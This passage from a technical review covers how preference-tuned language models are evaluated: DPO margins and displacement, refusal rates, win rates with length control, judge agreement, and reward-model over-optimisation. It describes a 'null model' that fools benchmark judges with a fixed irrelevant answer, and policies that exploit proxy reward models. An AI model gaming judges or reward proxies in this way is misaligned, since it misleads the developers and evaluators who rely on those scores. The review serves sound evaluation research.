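| DPO on gold pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | did not fall |

The filtering result is the most useful for choosing a measure, because filtering raised refusal rates even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. The supervised term made the chosen responses more likely but did less to raise refusal rates. The change in the log-probability of the chosen responses therefore did not predict which remedy would work best, and a developer who monitored it might have rejected the filtered run.

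Filtering probably worked by removing pairs with two similar answers, since pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, the refusal rate fell as it had on the full dataset. The fall after training on pairs of refusals is hard to explain without displacement, though training on pairs of non-refusals might be expected to reduce refusals anyway. The filter had to be strict, because refusal rates fell again when it kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

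The training settings may partly explain the size of the falls. The researchers tested five learning rates and chose the largest that still reduced the loss, so a smaller one might have done less damage. The gold runs used a learning rate five times smaller, which makes the comparison with them less direct. IPO produced the same pattern. The researchers do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common, and they acknowledge that developers have used DPO successfully on many models.

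### Near-perfect accuracy and no refusals

A good margin can also be misleading without displacement. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.72-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used existing pairs that the model had not written, and the paper describes the result as over-optimisation. The third trained a newer version of the model on about 28,400 pairs from one outside dataset, along with a second outside dataset, and did not make it safer either.

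In the second attempt, each pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer that the model had given. With $\beta = 0.1$, a short run of 24 steps had almost no effect. A run of 153 steps with twice the learning rate reached a training accuracy of about 1.0 and a margin of 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and apparently none of the four training requests that the researchers tried.

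In this run, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses rose to +0.85, which is a gain of 8.5 in log-probability when $\beta$ is 0.1. The model still did not write refusals, even though a chosen refusal had become nearly 5,000 times as likely on average.

Menezes and colleagues attribute this to how the margin is calculated. To score a refusal, the software computes each token's probability given all the earlier tokens of that refusal (teacher forcing). When the model answers freely, its first token largely determines whether it refuses. If the model strongly tends to comply, training can raise the probability of the rest of a refusal without making the model more likely to begin one.

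The margin can plausibly improve this much without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and each contributes equally to the gain of 8.5. Each token then becomes about 1.24 times as likely. If the first token had a probability of 0.1%, it would rise to only 0.12%, and the model would still almost always begin by complying.

The margin also cannot have extended to refusals in general. If training had raised the implicit reward of every refusal by 1.03 relative to every harmful answer, the odds of refusing would have increased by a factor of $e^{10.3}$, or about 30,000. A model that refused 1% of harmful requests before training would then have refused more than 99%. The newer version of the model refused about 1% to 3% before safety training. If the older version was similar, what it learned about the training pairs hardly extended to the answers it writes.

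The evidence is limited to one small model and a few training settings. Sixteen requests are also too few to measure a refusal rate well, since a model that refuses about 19% of the time could plausibly refuse none of them. But the test is enough to rule out a refusal rate close to what an accuracy of 1.0 might suggest. Menezes and colleagues describe the margin as perfect, although a margin has no maximum. At a margin of 1.03, the DPO loss on a pair is still about 0.31, so the loss could have fallen further, and a longer run might have changed the model's answers.

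They eventually made the newer model safe with supervised training on 1,539 examples of refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. The final version refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. The results depended heavily on the mixture. An earlier version refused all 16 harmful requests in a smaller test, but also half of the 34 legitimate ones.

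Supervised training also uses teacher forcing, so that alone can't explain why supervised training succeeded where DPO failed. A more likely reason is that the supervised loss stays high until every token of a refusal is likely in absolute terms. A first token with a probability of 0.1%, for example, adds 6.9 to that loss. DPO's loss falls by the same amount wherever in the response the gain comes from, and it can fall simply because the harmful answer becomes less likely. However, this is not a controlled comparison, because the two kinds of training also used different data and versions of the model.

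### Other reasons for a changed refusal rate

Refusals can fall after DPO for reasons other than displacement. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. All four complied with more harmful requests, refused fewer harmless ones, and improved in general accuracy. The researchers trace the change to Dolci pairs whose chosen responses comply with harmful requests. In that case, a rising margin accurately shows that the model is learning the labelled preferences, and the problem lies in the labels. Before blaming displacement, it is easy to check which responses are preferred in the data.

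Bhalla and colleagues restored refusals most consistently by changing the reward. They used the model's internal representations to measure how strongly a response expressed refusal, then adjusted the reward by a multiple of that score. A larger multiple made the models refuse harmful requests more often, and much of DPO's gain in general accuracy remained. These results also show that DPO can reduce refusals in models much larger than those in the other experiments, but they don't show that displacement is the cause at that size.

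DPO can also improve refusal rates while lowering the quality of the refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After supervised training and DPO, the models refused every harmful request in the test and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones. The supervised models had refused too many harmless requests, and DPO largely corrected this. But 94% to 95% of the refusals after DPO were of low quality, compared with 55% to 68% after supervised training alone. The paper notes that DPO rewards a response only for being preferred to another, so it does not reward fluent Hausa in itself. The refusal rate does not measure this decline in quality, but scoring quality has problems too, such as judges that decline to score sensitive items.

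Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse attacks disguised as harmless requests to use software tools. Under a strict count, even the best model failed to refuse two-thirds of the attacks. On average across the trained models, a majority vote gave a refusal rate 2.7 times the strict rate, and the mean refusal rate was 3.8 times the strict rate. A refusal rate is easier to interpret than a margin, but rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers count refusals the same way.

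### Whether falling chosen probability matters

Researchers disagree about whether a fall in the probability of chosen responses is a defect. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that this probability should fall when the reference model has had supervised training on the chosen responses. They use the KL-divergence argument from the section on training runs, which shows that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses must fall. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on a summarisation task with supervised training first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined while the margin grew. Without the supervised training, the average reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses' reward stayed above zero.

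This argument also helps to explain the SORRY-Bench results. The starting models wrote both answers in each pair, so the average log-ratio across chosen and rejected answers should fall in any run that changes the policy. The log-probability of the chosen answers could still rise, but only if that of the rejected ones fell by more. Other models wrote the gold answers, so no similar constraint applied, and the chosen ones became more likely. Part of the difference in chosen log-probability between those runs may reflect who wrote the answers rather than how well training went.

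Supervised training is not the only cause, however. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiment on models without it, the preferred token still lost between 0.10 and 0.99 of its probability at some point in the runs they list. More importantly, an expected fall can still be harmful. The KL argument covers the average over the reference model's responses and does not determine which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO moves probability from all the training data to "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

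Other papers treat the fall as a flaw in the loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both responses can collapse towards zero even when the loss is at its optimum, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar point. Both are right about what the loss allows, but neither shows that the model's answers get worse. As in the worked example, a model would practically never write a given long response word for word anyway, so the effect on its answers depends on which other responses gained probability.

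The papers also differ on what happens to good answers that are missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) presents a theorem that a training step leaves the likelihood of such answers unchanged. This can't hold in general for a language model, because every response depends on the same parameters. In OLMo-1B, for example, "Yes" became more likely even though the training pair contained only "No" and "Never". The paper's practical advice is still reasonable, since DPO has no direct way to favour a good answer that isn't in the data.

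*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When the researchers trained on many pairs together, pairs with related meanings interfered with one another, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. The effect of training on related responses could therefore be helpful, making good answers that aren't in the data more likely, or harmful, letting one pair undo what the model learned from another.

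Several papers try to describe the redistribution more precisely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses cases like the earlier toy example, in which a third response gains probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three patterns in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model: chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely, probability can concentrate on outputs the model already favours, and already unlikely responses can become far less likely. These patterns describe a training run in more detail than a margin does, but they do not show whether the favoured outputs are good.

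The risk seems to depend on what else the model is likely to write. Open-ended writing usually allows many good answers, so probability lost by the chosen answer has a fair chance of going to another good one. In mathematics few answers are correct, and Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement there is harmful. Refusals were also at risk in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though there are countless ways to turn down a request. The model already complied with about a quarter of the SORRY-Bench requests before DPO, so the lost probability was likely to go to harmful answers.

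A sample of new answers can distinguish these cases, but the log-probability of the chosen response can't. For refusals, the sample doesn't have to be large. With 218 requests, the number in the final Manacá test, a refusal rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect drops as large as Gemma's 26 points or Llama's 41.

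## Win rates: the case for them and what audits have found

Most answers from a chat model are harder to check than a refusal, so developers rely on win rates. Researchers also usually judge other measures against the win rate, as in the experiments where ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had begun to fall. A good mathematical argument supports this practice, but a win rate also depends on the judge, the prompts, the baseline and any adjustment for length. Changing one of these can change which model comes out ahead.

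### The theorem behind win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which measures of a model can be justified from preference data alone. Let $p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ be the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer $y$ to the baseline's answer $y_0$. They require a measure to have two properties:

- **Preference consistency.** If there is only one prompt, and the model and the baseline each always give one fixed answer, the score must equal $h(p)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. A model whose answer raters like more then always scores higher.
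- **Prevalence consistency.** If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be the same weighted average of their two scores. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines.

Any model can be described as a mixture of fixed answers, so the second property extends the first to every case. Proposition 3.3 of the paper states that only one kind of measure has both properties:

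$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\Big[\,h\big(p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the baseline. When $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and the DPO loss all fail the test because they weight answers by how often they occur in a dataset rather than by how often the model would write them. Generating fresh pairs throughout training would not fully repair the DPO loss, because the loss would still not be a fixed increasing function of the raters' preferences.

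The argument is convincing if one accepts prevalence consistency, but that assumption is stronger than it looks. It requires averaging, so it rules out any measure of a model's worst answers, which may be what a safety team cares about most. The theorem also covers only what preference data can justify, so it doesn't rule out refusal counts or checked mathematics answers, which use other information.

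Zhang and Ranganath leave $h$ open, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose raters prefer model A's answers to the baseline's 60% of the time on every prompt. They prefer model B's answers to the baseline's 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. Model A has the higher win rate, 60% to 57.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, model B leads by 0.78 to 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds is the same as the average reward apart from a constant, so a win rate and a perfect reward model could rank these two models differently.

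The developer also chooses the baseline. Suppose, under the Bradley-Terry model, that model A's answers always have a reward of 1, while model B's have a reward of 3 half the time and -2 otherwise. Against a baseline with a reward of 0, A wins 73% of comparisons and B wins 54%. Against a baseline with a reward of 3, A wins 12% and B wins 25%. A very strong baseline therefore favours a model that is occasionally excellent over one that is reliably decent. This may affect AlpacaEval 2, where small tuned models often win only 10% to 30% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and Ranganath show that the best possible model is the same for every baseline and every $h$ if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but real models fall short of that optimum, so their ranking can still change with either choice.

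Win rates also depend on the prompts and the raters. A high win rate on general chat is no evidence that a model gives good legal advice, and a language-model judge can replace human raters only if its judgments match theirs. In many of the experiments on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. These win rates therefore partly measure how well a model has learned to produce responses that GPT-4 models rate highly.

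### How a judge's verdicts become a win rate

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tuned model's answers with its own, in random order. Averaging its preferences over the 805 prompts gives the raw win rate.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the adjustment for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression for each model, which predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified notation:

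$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_x + c\,g(\ell - \ell_0)$$

The term $a$ captures how good the model is overall, $b_x$ captures how it does on prompt $x$, and $g$ is a function of the length difference that equals zero when the answers are equally long. After fitting, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted preferences over all prompts.

Suppose a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.50 to the model's answers being longer, subtracting that leaves -0.09. The length-controlled win rate is then about 48%, so the model narrowly loses to the baseline.

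According to *RainbowPO*, the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. People on Chatbot Arena vote between answers from two anonymous models, so the adjusted rankings match human votes more closely. The adjustment also made it much harder for a model to raise its score by writing longer answers. But leaderboards include very different models, and a measure that ranks those well may still be unreliable for comparing two versions of the same 7B model.

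Taken literally, Zhang and Ranganath's theorem supports only the raw win rate, because a length-controlled score depends on the lengths of the answers as well as on the judge's preferences. Length control can still be defended as an attempt to estimate the preferences of a judge who doesn't care about length. That aim is sensible, but no one can observe such a judge's verdicts, so the result depends on the regression being right. If longer answers are better partly because they contain more useful information, the length term will absorb some of that benefit and the adjustment will remove it.

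### Reversals between raw and length-controlled results

The two kinds of win rate can rank the same models differently. The table shows four comparisons from Meng and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues. Arena-Hard does not adjust for length.

| Experiment | Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
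| | CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Yuan and colleagues | DPO | 35.1% | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| | CPO | 34.9% | 39.9% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, Yuan and colleagues | DPO | 50.4% | 49.2% | 35.5% |
| | SimPO | 52.1% | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with stronger labels, Meng and colleagues | DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| | SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |

In the first comparison, DPO beats CPO with length control but loses on the other two measures. CPO's answers were 79% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 57% longer on Arena-Hard, and Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers. CPO's lead on Arena-Hard is the most certain of the three results, since the 95% intervals do not overlap. DPO's length-controlled lead of 3.0 points is less certain, because each figure has a standard deviation of 1.3. When Yuan and colleagues repeated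 the comparison, DPO's lead almost vanished, while CPO's raw lead grew to 8.5 points.

On Mistral-Nemo, SimPO and DPO swap ranks in the same way, but the gaps are only 1.6 to 2.8 points. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance with this number of prompts, so this reversal is weaker evidence than the one between DPO and CPO.

The last comparison involves no reversal, but it may be the most informative. DPO and SimPO have the same raw win rate. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and its entire 5.5-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 comes from the length adjustment. Someone who reads many answers a day might well prefer the model that does equally well in fewer words, but that doesn't show its answers are better.

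Length doesn't explain every disagreement between benchmarks. On Llama-3-Base, Yuan and colleagues' CPO model has a higher raw win rate than their DPO model (24.6% versus 21.9%) but a lower Arena-Hard score (12.2% versus 23.0%). The models may differ in how well they handle Arena-Hard's technical problems.

The gap between a model's raw and length-controlled win rates is also easy to misread. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, on the grounds that its length-controlled rate is consistently higher than its raw one. In their table, this is true in three of the four main settings, but on Mistral-Instruct the raw rate is higher (34.8% versus 32.1%). Even where the length-controlled rate is higher, the gap mostly reflects how long SimPO's answers are relative to the baseline's. Comparing their length with that of answers from the starting model or DPO would test more directly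 whether training made them longer.

A paper that reports only the raw win rate or only the length-controlled one omits important information. The raw rate measures how often the judge preferred a model's answers as written, and the length-controlled rate estimates how often it would prefer them if the compared answers were equally long. When a paper reports both rates and the average answer lengths, readers can see whether a method's advantage depends on the length adjustment.

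### The same method in two papers

Win rates also vary between papers that appear to run the same experiment. For DPO on Mistral-7B-Base, the length-controlled win rates given earlier were 15.1% from Meng and colleagues and 22.6% from Yuan and colleagues. That 7.5-point gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in either paper. On Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues report the higher score for DPO, 10.4% compared with 7.9%.

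Yuan and colleagues followed the earlier setup closely, down to the sampling temperature and batch size, but several things did differ:

- In the Base setting, each team fine-tuned its own starting model before preference tuning.
- Meng and colleagues tried more settings for DPO than Yuan and colleagues, who kept the run with the lowest validation loss.
- Yuan and colleagues generated answers with a newer version of vLLM, a program for running language models.
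- They also used some of the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released, without specifying which.

Five methods appear in both papers, which helps narrow down the cause. One of them, KTO, learns from individually labelled answers instead of pairs. The table gives the change in points from Meng and colleagues' result to Yuan and colleagues':

| Method | Base, length-controlled | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
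|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +7.5 | -2.5 | +8.3 | -0.9 |
| SimPO | +5.8 | -5.4 | +6.3 | -0.5 |
| CPO | +3.3 | -0.5 | +11.1 | -1.6 |
| SLiC | +0.7 | -1.9 | +8.3 | -2.0 |
| KTO | -0.2 | +1.0 | +10.5 | -0.4 |

In the Instruct setting, both teams started from the same released Mistral model and used the same preference pairs. Every method gained at least 6 points on AlpacaEval and lost slightly on Arena-Hard. It is unlikely that training improved separately for all five methods, and a difference in how the models generated their AlpacaEval answers seems more plausible. Both teams used random sampling for AlpacaEval but always chose the most probable next token for Arena-Hard, so a change in the sampling software could affect AlpacaEval scores without affecting Arena-Hard scores.

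The Base results are less uniform. KTO and SLiC barely moved, while DPO gained 7.5 points, so a general change in the evaluation can't fully explain them. Differences in the starting models or the chosen settings probably contributed. Neither paper tests any of these explanations, but evaluating both teams' checkpoints with the same setup would separate the effect of training from that of the evaluation.

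Simple errors can matter too. Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 10.8% for CPO on Llama-3-Base in their main results, but 12.3% in a more detailed table. The figures for three methods seem to have changed places between the two tables. None of this undermines comparisons within a paper, where every method goes through the same pipeline.

### Length and human verdicts

The standard complaint about LLM judges is that they prefer long answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts under different instructions, then used GPT-4 to judge those answers against its ordinary ones. Repeating the same answer three times lowered the win rate, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. Answers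 with about as much information as the ordinary ones but with faulty logic, bias or offensive language also lost heavily.

Instructions that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against itself from 50% to 70.2% without any training. The same instructions raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15.5% to 29.9%, a gain as large as many that papers attribute to preference tuning. A tuned model's win rate may likewise rise mainly because the model has learned to give detailed answers that it could already have written on request.

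Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work on language models to compare the answers, with five people assigned to each part of the dataset. The table gives the win rates for three sets of GPT-4 answers:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

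The raw win rate was closer to the human verdicts every time, and the length-controlled rate put the last two sets in the wrong order. The raw rate was also closer in all six comparisons for Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

Their evidence is good, but it does not quite establish that conclusion. The people in the study also preferred longer answers, and length control is designed to remove any preference for length, whether a person's or a judge's, so a length-controlled rate should differ from ordinary human verdicts in this test. It could still be the better choice for comparing training methods if the developer wants to know whether a method did more than make answers longer. The study does rule out reading a length-controlled win rate as a prediction of how often people would prefer the model's answers.

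Hu and colleagues propose controlling for length before the judge sees the answers. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 baseline answers, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000, and compares each new answer with a baseline of similar length. In the GPT-4 test, the judge's win rates were then within about one point of the human ones. This agreement is between overall rates, so people and the judge could still disagree about many individual answers. Writing to a word limit can also make a baseline answer worse, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and that would raise the win rate of any model compared with it.

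A test with AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of matched length, measured how much of DPO's benefit comes from length in Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer. It raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the matched-length win rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Length therefore accounted for between about a sixth and a third of the gain, which is enough to distort a comparison between two methods.

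### Cheating, style and substance

A judge can also be fooled. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control does not protect against this kind of attack.

Defenders of win rates usually reply that someone had to design the null model's answer to exploit the judge, and that anyone who read a few of its answers would notice at once. Ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce anything so extreme. But the paper warns that an attacker could make the cheating harder to see. Developers who repeatedly select models by win rate may also unintentionally reward milder versions of it. Reading a sample of the answers takes little time and catches the obvious cases.

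A more common worry, raised in the title of *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), is that judges reward confident, well-formatted writing over correct content. Hu and colleagues' results show that judges do penalise content when it is bad enough, but smaller losses of ability are harder to see in a win rate. When Meng and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%, but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 68.7% to 49.8%. With SimPO, the win rate reached 44.7% and accuracy fell to 50.7%.

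The judge may still have been right about the answers it saw. AlpacaEval consists mostly of general requests, so a model can improve on those while getting worse at mathematics. Meng and colleagues also suggest that a mismatch in prompt formatting may have lowered the mathematics scores. Other abilities improved after DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 51.7% to 59.0%. Win rates on one set of prompts need to be paired with tests that have checkable answers, because the judge can't penalise the loss of an ability that the prompts don't test.

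### When the judge refuses

A judge model can also refuse to score answers to safety prompts. When Menezes and colleagues evaluated their Brazilian Portuguese models, they had Claude score answers from 1 to 10, including answers to six safety prompts. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer was. The API returned each refusal as a normal response instead of an error, so the software left those items out and averaged the rest. The same thing had happened in eight of the project's earlier reports before anyone noticed.

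On the four safety items the judge scored, the final Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a competing model, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. On the much larger refusal test, Manacá did better, refusing 97.2% of the harmful requests compared with 70.6% for Tucano2-qwen. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the judge was scoring the quality of each answer, but four items are far too few to support a conclusion about either model.

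These were scores for single answers, but refusals could distort a pairwise win rate in the same way. Suppose a model wins 45 of 90 judged comparisons and the judge refuses to assess 10 more. Its win rate is 50% if the evaluator drops those 10, but 45% if the software records them as losses. The missing prompts are also likely to be the most sensitive ones, where safety training should make the biggest difference. Menezes and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's refusals for each item. This solves the counting problem, but a second judge would still have to assess the missing answers.

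A judge's scores can depend on its prompt, even when it scores every answer. Menezes and colleagues cite Zhang's study of 400 harmful requests, in which changing the prompt shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

### How often judges agree with people

The best-known argument for using language models as judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges in a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in the same study agreed with one another about 81% of the time when neither person called a tie, and 63% of the time with ties included.

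More recent results depend heavily on the task. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked 288 people to compare arguments about banning single-use plastics. GPT-5-mini, as the judge, agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is less erratic than an individual. At 56% agreement between two people, a typical person should side with the majority of a large group at most about 67% of the time, so the judge was probably a little better than one person at predicting the group. The test covered only one topic and one judge.

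Agreement among judges is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence. In *MindTailor*, which compares systems for emotional support, pairs of judges picked the same winner 82% to 91% of the time when neither called a tie. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports average agreement of 78%, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and these two averages imply that chance alone would produce roughly 64% agreement. Agreement was lowest for two models of the same family, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. This matters for preference tuning, where researchers often compare models that differ only in their training loss.

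Judges may also agree because they share biases. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which covers 42 judges, argues that consensus among language models is not the same as alignment with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human judgments more closely than one large judge did. A panel can therefore help if its members make different mistakes.

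A judge's rate of agreement with humans isn't enough on its own to establish whether its win rates rank models correctly. Suppose a judge reverses the human verdict on a random 20% of pairs. A true win rate of 60% would then appear as 56%, and one of 55% as 53%. The order stays the same, and more prompts would make up for the precision lost to the smaller gap. But if those errors all favour longer answers, the judge could rank a verbose model above a better one, and adding prompts would make the wrong result look more certain.

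The more useful test is whether a judge ranks models in the same order as people do. *DSArena* (2026), a benchmark for data-science reports, compares three current judges with human votes on 500 pairs, then compares the resulting rankings. The choice of judge can affect the rankings, as the title of *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) indicates.

The many human votes on Chatbot Arena provide one check on the win rate of SimPO's best-known model. Meng and colleagues tuned Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO and raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a GPT-4 Turbo version. On Chatbot Arena, tuning moved the model from 36th place to 25th, first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Voters therefore agreed with AlpacaEval's judge that tuning had improved the model, but a developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have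 expected it to rank near the top of Chatbot Arena.

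## Reward-model scores: what they predict and where they fail

An explicit reward model is one of the cheapest ways to grade a tuned policy's answers, because it needs no baseline answers and no paid judge. Like a judge, it only approximates what people prefer. Developers also often use the same reward model to train the policy, which makes its scores less reliable as an evaluation.

### How a score becomes a grade

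The simplest grade is the mean score of the policy's own answers:

$$\bar r(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

A mean reward-model score of 2.1 has little meaning by itself. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. Researchers can use mean scores to compare two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model, but means from different reward models are not comparable.

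Researchers often plot the mean score against the KL divergence from the reference model. The plot shows how far each policy diverged from that model to reach a given score.

Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the original policy, by a divergence that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate directly from N:

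$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Grading with the training target

Every reward model overrates some answers, and optimising against it favours those answers. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. With best-of-16 selection, the winning answer scores 2.50 above average on the reward model, but its true quality is 1.25 above average. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. In both cases, half of the apparent gain is error. A second reward model with independent errors would, on average, score the winners correctly at 1.25 and 2.29, because its errors did not affect which answers were selected.

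The same problem can arise in DPO when a reward model labels the preference pairs, as in some of Meng and colleagues' experiments. The policy learns to favor what the reward model overrates as well as what it rates correctly, and a high score from the same model doesn't show which of the two the policy is producing.

A second reward model helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than the other reward models did. A reward model built on Llama might therefore favour a tuned Llama model over an equally good tuned Qwen model.

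### Over-optimisation against a gold model

Measuring how quality changes as a policy optimises a reward model would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimised policies against the proxies by reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. At each stage of optimisation, they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score.

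As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants, the gold score under best-of-N selection followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it on results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning results followed the formula with a logarithm. Rafailov and colleagues later applied that formula to DPO, where the same rise and fall occurs without an explicit reward model.

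Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A single pass through four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but four passes through the same comparisons didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

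The experiments also showed limits of plotting score against divergence. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N selection, so the plot isn't a fair way to compare the two. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without a measurable gain in the gold score. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty helped, but its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

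In the worked example, with simple random error, true quality still rises whenever the reward model's score does, but half as fast. The fall in the gold score must therefore have an additional cause, such as larger errors on the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

The main doubt about this design is whether the gold model is a good substitute for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may all miss the same flaws that a human reader would notice. If so, the real decline could start earlier than it does in these curves.

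### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, no policy can gain more than

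$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and the policy risks over-optimising. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. For best-of-N selection, that is enough to choose from about ten times as many answers.

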